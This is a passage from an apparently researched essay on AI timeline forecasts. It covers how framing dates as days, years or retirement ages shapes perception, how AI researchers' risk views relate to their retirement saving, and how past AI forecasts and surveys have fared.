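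The two lines of research suggest opposite effects for Altman's phrase. If Lewis and Oyserman are right, "a few thousand days" should make superintelligence seem nearer than "six to fourteen years" would. But the phrase gives a delay rather than a date, so "between 2030 and 2038" might make it seem nearer still. If the 7% figure held for a wait of 5,000 days, the date would feel about a year closer, but Bröder and Krauß tested only periods of less than a year.

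Lewis and Oyserman's participants had to guess from the unit alone, whereas Altman also gave his readers a number, and "thousand" may sound like a lot. Lewis and Oyserman leave open when people respond to the size of a number instead of its unit. Read and colleagues offered participants sums of money on fixed dates. People generally discount future gains more steeply than future losses, so the effect could differ for readers who fear superintelligence.

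The larger difference is that superintelligence may not arrive in the stated period, or at all. A calendar year could make a forecast sound more definite as well as nearer, so a reader might believe "2030" more readily than "in five or six years". Neither group of experimenters measured this effect, since they asked people about timing, saving and money, but not how likely they thought the event was.

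## Comparing a forecast year with a person's retirement age

Altman gave his forecast in days, which readers had to convert to years. Other speakers give no number and instead tie the forecast to a stage in the listener's life, such as retirement, which comes in different years for different listeners. Some people in AI even conclude that saving for retirement is pointless.

### Lifetimes, college funds and pensions

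The loosest comparison is between a forecast year and a person's whole lifetime. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created* claims that human-level AI "is likely to arrive in your lifetime". It gives the years 2047 for tasks, 2073 for the merged question and 2116 for occupations. A reader aged 25 in 2026 would be 46, 72 and 115 in those years, and a reader aged 60 would be 81, 107 and 150. The claim fits the younger reader on the first two dates, but fits the older reader only on the first, and only if that reader lives past 80.

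Parents can make a similar comparison with their children's ages. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon, who were not saving for their children's college because they expected AI to become smarter than most humans. The children were 8 and 6, so they would reach college age in about 2033 and 2035. The couple's decision implied a forecast that such AI would arrive by then, although the article does not give one.

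The same article makes the comparison in a joke about Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks was not paying into his 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, and the joke was that "there's no Vanguard fund that targets the Singularity as a retirement date". Vanguard, an investment company, sells funds named after the year in which a customer expects to retire.

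Two years later Hendrycks made the comparison himself. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), in The Atlantic, reported that Hendrycks expected everything to be fully automated before he could draw on any retirement funds. He was in his late twenties in 2023, and Americans can usually withdraw from retirement accounts without a penalty from age 59½, so he was allowing until roughly the mid-2050s. A reader close to retirement could easily have imagined a much earlier date. His forecast was still bold, because AI Impacts' respondents gave 2098 for the full automation of labour.

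### One forecast for people of three ages

Americans born in 1960 or later can claim full Social Security retirement benefits at 67. Someone aged 25 in 2026 will reach that age in 2068, a 45-year-old in 2048 and a 60-year-old in 2033. The table compares those years with four of the forecasts described earlier.

| Forecast year | Milestone | Aged 25 | Aged 45 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | 41 years before retirement | 21 years before | 6 years before |
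| 2042 | HLMI (AI Impacts) | 26 years before | 6 years before | 9 years after |
| 2050 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (LEAP experts) | 18 years before | 2 years after | 17 years after |
| 2098 | Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | 30 years after | 50 years after | 65 years after |

The answer is the same for everyone under the first and last forecasts. Under either of the other two, it depends on when a person retires, so a speaker who tells a mixed-age audience that human-level AI will come "before you retire" is misinforming some of them.

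None of the four milestones is superintelligence, which the rough calculation from Müller and Bostrom's medians put at about 2069, a year after the youngest of the three retires.

### What "before" and "after" leave out

A person aged 43 in 2026 will turn 67 in 2050, the year LEAP's median expert gave for AGI. That date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without the assumption, the chance that AGI arrives before this person retires is about 40%, rather than 50%. The panel's answers, with straight lines drawn between the known points, give the following chances at other ages.

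| Age in 2026 | Turns 67 in | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2068 | About 62% |
| 36 | 2057 | About 49% |
| 43 | 2050 | About 40% |
| 45 | 2048 | About 36% |
| 60 | 2033 | Under 20% |

The correct cutoff age for an even chance is therefore in the mid-thirties. A speaker who left out the condition would put it at 43.

The chance that AGI arrives before a person retires also changes gradually with age, but comparing a single forecast date with a retirement year gives only "before" or "after". With the 2050 date, a 45-year-old who retires in 2048 is told that AGI will come too late to affect their career, while a 42-year-old who retires in 2051 is told that it will come in time. Their chances of seeing AGI before they retire differ by only about five percentage points.

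A wide forecast can span the retirement dates of all listeners. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates for an Automated Coder run from June 2027, six years before the 60-year-old retires, to October 2070, two years after the 25-year-old does. Writers can describe such a spread without technical terms. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) reports that a few experts think human-level AI will never come, some think it will take a long time, and many expect it within a few decades. That description includes the experts who said "never", and readers of any age can use it.

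The comparison also assumes that careers will go on as they do now. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, a 45-year-old might not have a job to retire from in 2048. Work might also change little for years after 2042, because that date is for when the technology becomes feasible, not when it is adopted. Governments could also change the pension age. If it rose to 70, the 45-year-old would retire in 2051, and the 2050 forecast would fall before retirement instead of after it, even though the forecast itself had not changed.

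### Why the comparison may persuade

Psychologists use *psychological distance* to mean how remote an event feels. An event can feel remote because it is far off in time or space, will happen to other people, or may not happen at all. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed the idea, argued that people think about remote events in general terms and near ones in concrete detail. In one of their early experiments, people who imagined doing something next year tended to describe its purpose, while those who imagined doing it tomorrow tended to describe the actions involved.

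If they are right, "before you retire" could make a forecast feel closer by tying it to the listener's own life. But many 25-year-olds think of retirement as about the most distant thing they will ever have to plan for, so the phrase could also make AI feel further away. "Before you turn 50" would mean nearly the same to them as "by 2050", and might well alarm them more.

A second line of research concerns people's connection to their future selves. In 2009, Hal Hershfield and his colleagues found that people who felt more similar to their future selves had saved more money. This was only a correlation, and people with savings may simply find the future easier to think about. In one of the group's 2011 experiments, participants wore virtual-reality headsets and saw their own face in a virtual mirror, either digitally aged or at its present age. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among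 several uses. Those who had seen the older face put an average of $172 into a retirement account, compared with $80 for the others.

Mentioning a person's retirement is a much weaker prompt than showing them their own face at 70, and how people divide up imaginary money is a poor guide to what they do with their salaries. The experiment also measured how much people would set aside for a future they took for granted, while a forecast of superintelligence puts that future in doubt. A listener who feels close to their older self might worry more about AI, or might save more.

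No published study appears to have tested the retirement comparison on AI dates, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could tell 43-year-olds that a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving "by 2050", "within 24 years" or "before you turn 67", and ask how near, how likely and how worrying it seems. The three wordings describe the same date, so any difference in the answers would come from the wording. Repeating the test with 25-year-olds would show whether a distant retirement makes AI seem distant too.

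### The case for using it

A 45-year-old deciding whether to retrain needs to know whether a milestone may come during the 22 years in which they still depend on a salary, and comparing the forecast year with their retirement age shows this. Whether the milestone comes in 2042 or 2044 matters much less to them. The comparison also makes decades easier to grasp, because most adults have some idea of how long they have left at work.

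Comparing a forecast year with a person's retirement age is honest as long as the speaker states the milestone, the probability and whose retirement it is. A speaker could fairly tell one listener, "You are 43, and this panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI, as it defines the term, before you turn 67." The shorter "AGI by 2050" leaves out the probability and the panel's definition.

### Musk's advice not to save

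In January 2026, Elon Musk said on the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives his reasons in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Musk expected AI to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and humanoid robots eventually to outnumber people. He expected production to grow so much that everyone would have a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income", and AI to provide better medical care within five years than anyone can get today. *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, published by the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, reports that he was still making the argument in October.

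People who were ten to twenty years away from turning 67 when Musk spoke were between 47 and 57. They have the most to lose by following his advice, because they are in their last years of earning and would have little time to recover if he is wrong.

A forecast about AI can't support advice not to save for retirement without a further claim about who will get the money. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* quotes Musk as saying that saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". That is too strong, because AI could exceed all human intelligence by 2030 and still leave most of the gains with the owners of a few companies. Diamandis had asked whether governments would tax corporate profits and pay them out as income. By Gizmodo's account, Musk hesitated and moved on to his advice about retirement, leaving unanswered the question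 on which that advice most depends. Olivia Mitchell, a pensions economist at the Wharton business school, also objected that greater wealth from AI does not guarantee that everyone will share in it, according to Dagens PS. Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* reports that she called the advice risky and potentially damaging.

Allison Schrager replied to Musk in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. She went through several futures:

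- AI turns out like electricity or the railways. Those inventions transformed life, but growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. Share prices rise, though not by enough to make up for a lack of savings.
- AI speeds up invention itself. It might cure cancer, in which case people would live longer and need more years of income, and human carers would probably charge more.
- AI disappoints. The data centres don't pay for themselves and share prices fall for years, so people need their savings badly.
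- AI kills everyone. Saving is then pointless, but she thinks this far too unlikely to guide anyone's plans.

People should save in the first three, and Schrager concludes that the purpose of saving is to protect against not knowing which future will come. She leaves out the future Musk described, in which goods are so plentiful that money hardly matters. She would presumably say that human care will always cost something, but her conclusion holds without that claim, because a person who saves and then finds that everything is free has lost very little.

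Gizmodo argues that people who saved will still get everything they want if Musk is right, including the luxuries they went without, while people who followed his advice will be old and poor if he is wrong. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* adds that Musk has almost unlimited money to fall back on if he is wrong, while many Americans have only their retirement savings. The limited evidence available suggests that the public is unconvinced by him. In Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, about 94% of roughly 200 newsletter readers said they would stick to their savings plans, though business newsletter readers who choose to answer such a question are not typical savers.

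### Researchers who expect disaster

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches the same conclusion as Musk from the opposite forecast. He told The Atlantic in 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't "expect the world to be around". Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports on his October 2026 conversation with the magazine's chief executive. In it, he put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 50% and said he had not paid into his 401(k) for a decade. He therefore stopped in about 2016, long before ChatGPT and before any of the forecasts in the table above. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that he stopped when he left software engineering to work full time on AI safety.

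Other outlets changed what the experts had said when they retold the 2025 interviews. Tangermann, in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, wrote for Futurism that Hendrycks also expected humanity to be gone by his retirement. Hendrycks had told Wong that he expected full automation and was also unsure whether humanity would survive. Tangermann's headline gives all the experts the same reason for not saving, that they "assume AI will kill us all by then". Soares is far more pessimistic than most researchers, but he told Mint's source that he does not think extinction is inevitable and is doing everything he can to prevent it.

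Hendrycks gave another reason in 2023, when he told Marketplace that he saw a substantial long-run risk of catastrophe, such as a war involving AI, and wanted his money where he could reach it. Someone who keeps money out of a pension for that reason may still be saving as much as anyone else.

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety experts, including Soares, how their fears affected their finances. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and the Greek newspaper Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* ("Pension or Apocalypse?", 2026) report their answers.

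| Expert | Estimate of the risk from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays in the maximum |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in the next 2–20 years | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped about ten years ago |
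| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Disaster on the scale of Covid "quite likely" within five years without precautions | Has changed nothing |

Six people chosen for their views can't show how AI researchers in general behave, as Business Insider acknowledged, but they do show that an alarming forecast doesn't settle what a person will do with their money. Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic of the six, saves as much as he can. He reasons that there is still a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would rather not be poor if it happens. His case for saving is stronger than that, because his 99.9% forecast covers a hundred years, and humanity could die out long after he has retired and spent his savings.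 To decide how much to save, he needs the chance of disaster before and during his retirement, which he didn't give.

Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, saves more because AI might take his job. He has put part of his money into companies that make memory chips or run data centres for AI, and keeps about half in broad global share funds. If AI replaces his work, the chip and data-centre companies should do well just when he needs the money. If AI disappoints, he will lose on the shares but can earn the money back over many years of work. The plan suits someone with most of a career ahead, but a 60-year-old who lost the same bet would have only a few years of salary to recover the money.

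### A rule for saving less

One member of the effective altruism movement proposed a simple rule that falls between saving nothing for retirement and saving as usual. A person estimates the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, will *not* arrive before they retire, and saves that percentage of what they would otherwise save. Someone who sees a 40% chance of it arriving before they retire would save 60% as much, or $6,000 a year instead of $10,000. The reasoning is that savings will be useless if AI kills everyone and unnecessary if it makes everyone rich.

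Under the rule, with LEAP's chances for AGI as a stand-in, the 43-year-old would save 60% of the normal amount, the 25-year-old about 38% and the 60-year-old more than 80%. But Metaculus forecasters gave general AI an even chance of arriving by October 2032, shortly before the 60-year-old turns 67. On that forecast, the 60-year-old would save less than half the normal amount in their last years at work. The two groups define their milestones differently, and neither definition requires society to be transformed, so both sets of numbers may overstate the chance of transformation, which is the chance the rule is based on.

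A more basic problem with the rule is that if transformative AI doesn't arrive, the saver will have a whole retirement to fund, not 60% of one. They will have to live on a reduced pension throughout, and being short of money in old age hurts more than a little extra spending in middle age helps.

As a simplified example, suppose a person works for forty years on a constant income and is then retired for twenty, with no state pension and no return on savings. They think there is a 40% chance that AI will make savings irrelevant just as they retire. Without AI, they could spend the same amount every year by saving a third of their income. Under the rule they save a fifth, so they spend 80% of their income while working and, if AI doesn't arrive, have only 40% of that income to live on each year in retirement.

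Economists often assume that a given *percentage* change in spending matters equally to rich and poor. On that assumption, the best plan is to make spending in retirement 60% of spending at work. If *s* is the share of income saved, forty years of saving pay for twenty years of spending 2*s*, so

2*s* = 0.60 × (1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.6 / 2.6 = 23%.

This is 69% of the normal amount. Many people fear poverty more than this calculation reflects. Economists measure this fear with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 in the calculation above. If it is 3, the 0.60 becomes its cube root, 0.84, and the person should save about 89% of the normal amount.

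| Plan | Share of income saved | Compared with normal saving | Yearly spending in retirement if AI doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore AI | 33% | 100% | 67% of income |
| The rule | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Risk aversion of 1 | 23% | 69% | 46% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 30% | 89% | 59% |

The person who proposed the rule also suspected that its figure was somewhat too low, but defended it as simple enough for people to use. The example suggests that the error is small for people who can tolerate a lean retirement and large for people who can't. A state pension would reduce the error by preventing the worst outcomes.

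Savings could also matter in a future where AI makes shares soar but people still have to pay for housing, care or medicine. Suppose a quarter of the 40% belongs to futures like this. Savings then matter with a probability of 70% instead of 60%, and the person with a risk aversion of 1 should save 26% of their income, or 78% of the normal amount. The size of the return doesn't change how much this person should save, because each dollar saved buys more but fewer dollars are needed, and the two effects cancel out. A more cautious person who was sure of high returns would save a little less, because a smaller fund would be enough. But nobody can be sure of high returns. Today's share prices may already reflect AI's expected success, and in Schrager's third future those prices fall.

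The proposal exempts people who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon, because they will need savings well before retirement. It also exempts people whose employers add generously to their contributions. It relies on its readers being young enough to change course. With retirement at 67, a 25-year-old who saves too little until 30 has 37 years to make up for it, while a 60-year-old who waits five years to see whether the forecasts were right has only two years before retirement.

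## Whether forecasters choose dates within their own careers, and how old forecasts fared

Critics suspect that forecasters' careers and life expectancies affect the dates they give. Some say that forecasters predict a life-saving technology will arrive in time to save them. Others say that forecasters prefer a date after they have stopped working, when nobody can hold them to it. Old predictions give little support to either idea, though many of the predicted dates fall around twenty years after the prediction was made.

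Among forecasts whose dates have passed, surveys and panels have often underestimated AI progress, while most of the people who made bold public predictions about 2025 overestimated it.

### A lifetime, a career or twenty years

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, wrote that the two years matched for every predictor. Maes did not publish the talk or keep the data.

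In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) turned an observation by Pattie Maes into a general law, which he named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. Kelly looked up predictions of the "singularity", by which he meant the arrival of the first superhuman AI, and found that half fell within the predictor's lifetime if everyone lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, because only half the predictions fit even when very long lives are assumed. Kelly also suggested a more innocent explanation, that people find it hard to imagine a world in which they are dead.

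In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called two decades a "sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change", near enough to hold people's attention and far enough away for unknown breakthroughs to happen first. He argued that a technology that will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably already exists as a laboratory prototype. He added that twenty years may be close to what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong. He made this remark in passing and offered no data on forecasters' careers.

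The ideas imply different dates for forecasters of different ages. The table assumes retirement at 67 and death at 80.

| Forecaster's age | Just before death | Just after retirement | "Sweet spot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 years away | 37 years away | 20 years away |
| 60 | 20 years away | 7 years away | 20 years away |

If forecasters chose dates with their own deaths or careers in mind, older forecasters would give nearer dates than younger ones, but age would make no difference if they simply liked to say "twenty years from now".

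At least one forecaster has openly taken his age into account. When Brooks began publishing dated predictions in 2018, he stopped at 2050 because he would then be 95 and probably too tired to argue about whether he had been right. He chose 2050 as the cutoff for his predictions, not as the date when any particular technology would arrive.

### Armstrong and Sotala's test

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested both ideas on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them from the literature for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. If the prediction was for superintelligence or a weaker AI instead, he used its date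 unchanged.

Of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 predictions by people they labelled experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by others (39%). Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and their time spans looked much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts and might be repeating old mistakes.

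They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the Maes–Garreau claim.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the published data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. A different column recorded how the person had arrived at the date, and exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority" there. That label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons as well as non-experts who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

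Armstrong then compared the predictions again, using groups based on what people actually did.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were much more likely than other AI researchers to expect it within 25 years. But the groups are small. The data included only 13 predictions by AGI researchers, so 54% is seven predictions.

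The preference for dates about twenty years away remains after the correction. If the 78% of predictions that fell within 75 years had been spread evenly over that time, about 16% of all predictions would have been 10 to 25 years ahead, but 36% were. The preference was weaker among AI researchers outside AGI, the group whose opinion most people would want, at 27%.

AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and adding some that were missing. This left 65 predictions. In this version, described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. It would have been strongly negative if people had predicted dates near the end of their lives or careers. This result fits Bostrom's suggestion about attention better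 than his remark about careers.

Another, simpler explanation for part of the cluster is that the collection contains only people who chose to speak. Someone who thinks AI is a century away has little reason to say so publicly. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, though it could match the groups only roughly.

The test doesn't entirely refute Maes's original observation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that copying a mind into a computer would save a person from death directly, whereas human-level AI would not, so wishful thinking could affect predictions of mind copying but not of human-level AI. Superintelligence falls in between, since Kelly's subjects hoped that a superhuman AI would invent the copying technology. Many of today's best-known forecasters fear that superintelligence will kill them, so wishful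 thinking would lead them to give later dates.

The career explanation also fits recent forecasts badly. Kokotajlo, Musk and Altman have all given dates within a few years, when they will still be working and the public can still blame them if they are wrong.

### What a constant distance shows

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the expected arrival of human-level AI had been receding by one year per year since the 1940s. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), describes a similar rule, Platt's Law, that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. In AI Impacts' collection, predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits, but most of them were made within a single twenty-year period, so the comparison is a weak test of the rule. The six oldest predictions, made before 1980, all gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years.

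A date that always stays twenty years away looks like a habit, because forecasters ought to learn something as time passes. It isn't always irrational, though. Suppose someone thinks AI needs one unpredictable breakthrough, with the same 3.4% chance of happening every year. The chance that it has not happened after twenty years is

0.966²⁰ = 0.50, or 50%,

so the median date is twenty years away. If ten years pass without the breakthrough, the chance for each future year is still 3.4%, and the median is again twenty years away. This forecaster has moved the date by ten years without making a mistake.

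People who expect AI to result from steady progress, such as computers reaching the processing power of the brain, can't use the excuse, because their date should stay where it is unless progress turns out slower than they had thought. Forecasts that always put AI the same number of years away also aren't evidence about whether it is possible. Bostrom attributed the early failures to the pioneers' underestimating the technical difficulties, which leaves open how large the remaining difficulties are.

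Collections of predictions are also weak evidence because different people speak in different decades. Repeated surveys with the same questions are a better test. Alexander compared the dates that AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2016 and 2022 for 32 specific achievements. If respondents had kept to their dates, the change would have been zero, and if they had always predicted the same wait, the dates would have moved six years later. The median change was three years. Respondents moved a few dates much earlier, including the date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest, which went from 2051 to 2027.

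Survey respondents no longer place HLMI a constant number of years away. The expected wait fell by 19 years, from 37 in mid-2022 to 18 in December 2024, although only two and a half years had passed. Habit alone can't explain this drop, and the respondents were probably reacting to ChatGPT and its successors.

They may have overreacted. By Alexander's account, Metaculus forecasters had overreacted once before. Their date for the easier of the site's two AGI questions fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, then rose by about fifteen years for no clear reason. It fell again in April 2022, when Google published a model that some users said only confirmed what they already believed.

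In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that the shift is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved the same way. This agreement is some evidence, but the methods are not fully independent, because the people who use them follow the same news. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and gave a date of 2052. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040, partly because OpenAI's language models had impressed her more than she expected.

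### How the survey milestones turned out

Nobody can yet grade a forecast of superintelligence, but AI Impacts' respondents also forecast when AI would reach nearer milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. In June 2023 Alexander checked the milestone forecasts from the 2016 survey. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% range, because AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, which they had been nearly sure it would do by then.

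The 2022 survey did much worse when Alexander graded it in 2023. Nine achievements had come earlier than the median forecast and none had come later. But the earliest median date in the survey was 2024, so no achievement could have been late yet.

The better evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Even if each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance, only about three should have happened. ChatGPT, released within three months of the survey, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

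AI Impacts had kept the 2016 questions unchanged, including some about things AI could already do, and some respondents gave future dates for these. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the survey asked only about things that had not happened yet. This can't explain the errors about ChatGPT, because AI had not yet reached those five milestones.

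It is hard to decide what counts as success. Alexander calls his grading subjective, and he grades two of the achievements differently in different parts of his article. In grading the 2016 survey, he judges that AI can already transcribe speech in a variety of accents as well as a person and build a three-dimensional model from a video. He judges that it can do neither when he grades the 2022 survey. With the second set of verdicts, the 2016 result would be four early and six late, instead of an even split.

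Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. In both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, people put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium-sounding tasks five to ten years away and hard-sounding ones about fifty. AI happened to reach many of the medium-sounding tasks about six years after the first survey, so the same timelines were good forecasts in 2016 and bad ones in 2022. The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master the tasks also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

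### Panels, benchmarks and public predictions

The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts (XPT) provides a second set of forecasts to check. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. Some asked how high the best AI scores would be on three benchmark tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the scores AI reached.

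| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A 20% forecast isn't wrong merely because the event happens, but three such surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error. If the results had been independent, the chance of all three would have been 2.3% by the experts' numbers and 0.13% by the superforecasters'. The true figures are higher, because better language models raise all three scores. Even so, the chance of all three by the superforecasters' numbers is at most 7.2%, the lowest of their three probabilities.

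The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war as well as AI. The superforecasters' good record on other subjects evidently did not keep them from underestimating AI. Todd's 2026 review of more recent forecasts found the same pattern.

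A later group did better on benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress in 2025, and 421 answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Revenue was about twice what the group had predicted, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo.

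In a self-assessment on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one participant reported having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. The participant noted that this was the opposite of the usual view, which is that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

*AI 2027* was close on OpenAI's revenue, forecasting $18 billion a year when the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also forecast that the company's value would reach $500 billion in June 2025, but that happened in October.

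People who volunteer striking predictions have tended instead to overestimate AI. Of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, eight were overestimates, one of them only narrowly. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The company did not achieve this. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year.

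Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single AI would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. Most of the other forecasters overestimated AI, but jessicata underestimated it, expecting it to keep failing at a type of word puzzle that newer models could solve.

Of the company leaders' dates for AGI or superintelligence described earlier, only Musk's date of 2025 has passed, and it was wrong. AI researchers have a longer and worse record. In AI Impacts' collection, the median date in their predictions from before 2000 was 1988, though there were only seven such predictions.

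### Does a good short-term record support a date for superintelligence?

Armstrong and Sotala thought that a good record on short-term predictions gives some support to a forecast of when AI will arrive. They wanted people who predict AI to make smaller predictions along the way, so that others could see whether they knew what they were talking about. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about the next year has probably understood what drives progress. Such a record matters most for early dates. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, most of the progress towards it will happen in the next three years, so someone who predicts those years well is also well placed to predict the arrival.

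Short-range forecasts also have some value, even for AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which the site's forecasts clearly beat a simple statistical rule. The improvement was 1.25 points across all questions and a smaller but still substantial 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI.

The main argument against relying on such a record is that forecasters with very different views of the future can agree about next year. Suppose one forecaster thinks some measure of AI's ability doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every six. After a year, the first expects it to have grown eightfold and the second fourfold, and a noisy measurement might not distinguish the two. After ten years, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1,024. One correct guess about a benchmark is therefore little evidence of which forecaster is right about the 2030s.

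The kind of progress needed may also change. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight. People can estimate reasonably well when a company will finish a video game, but mathematicians rarely try to date the proof of a famous conjecture. Benchmark scores have mostly risen through grind. If superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had, years of accurate benchmark forecasts won't show when someone will have it.

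Participants in AI Digest's survey were about right on how well AI would do on tests in 2025, but wrong by a factor of two about how much customers would pay for it that year. This is a more practical reason to doubt dates for superintelligence, because forecasters have to judge what test scores imply about abilities far greater than any test has measured, and they have never had feedback on such judgements. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved AGI forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

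A bad short-term record is therefore more informative than a good one. Listeners have reason to discount a superintelligence date from someone who repeatedly expects too much of the coming year. Accurate forecasts of the coming year are only weak evidence for a forecaster's date, because the near term is the easiest to predict.

The surveys, panels and individuals also erred in different directions, so their record doesn't justify moving every date earlier or every date later. Alexander warned in 2023 that people use the unreliability of forecasts to justify such shifts, each assuming that only the other side is biased. He concluded that transformative AI would probably arrive between 2033 and 2063, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

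Forecasters could make near-term results more useful by saying in advance which ones would change their long-range dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider late dates if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. People who forecast early dates could do the same, for example by naming a year by which AI must have taken over most of a company's research if they are right.

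## An experiment that told people 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University and Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, gave American adults different dates for the arrival of AI that could take their jobs. A nearer date generally did not make people more worried, and no date changed which policies they supported. The experiment tested whether a near date affects people more than a distant one. This is assumed both by people who publicize early dates for advanced AI, often hoping to make the public prepare, and by people who fear that such dates will cause panic.

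### What participants read and answered

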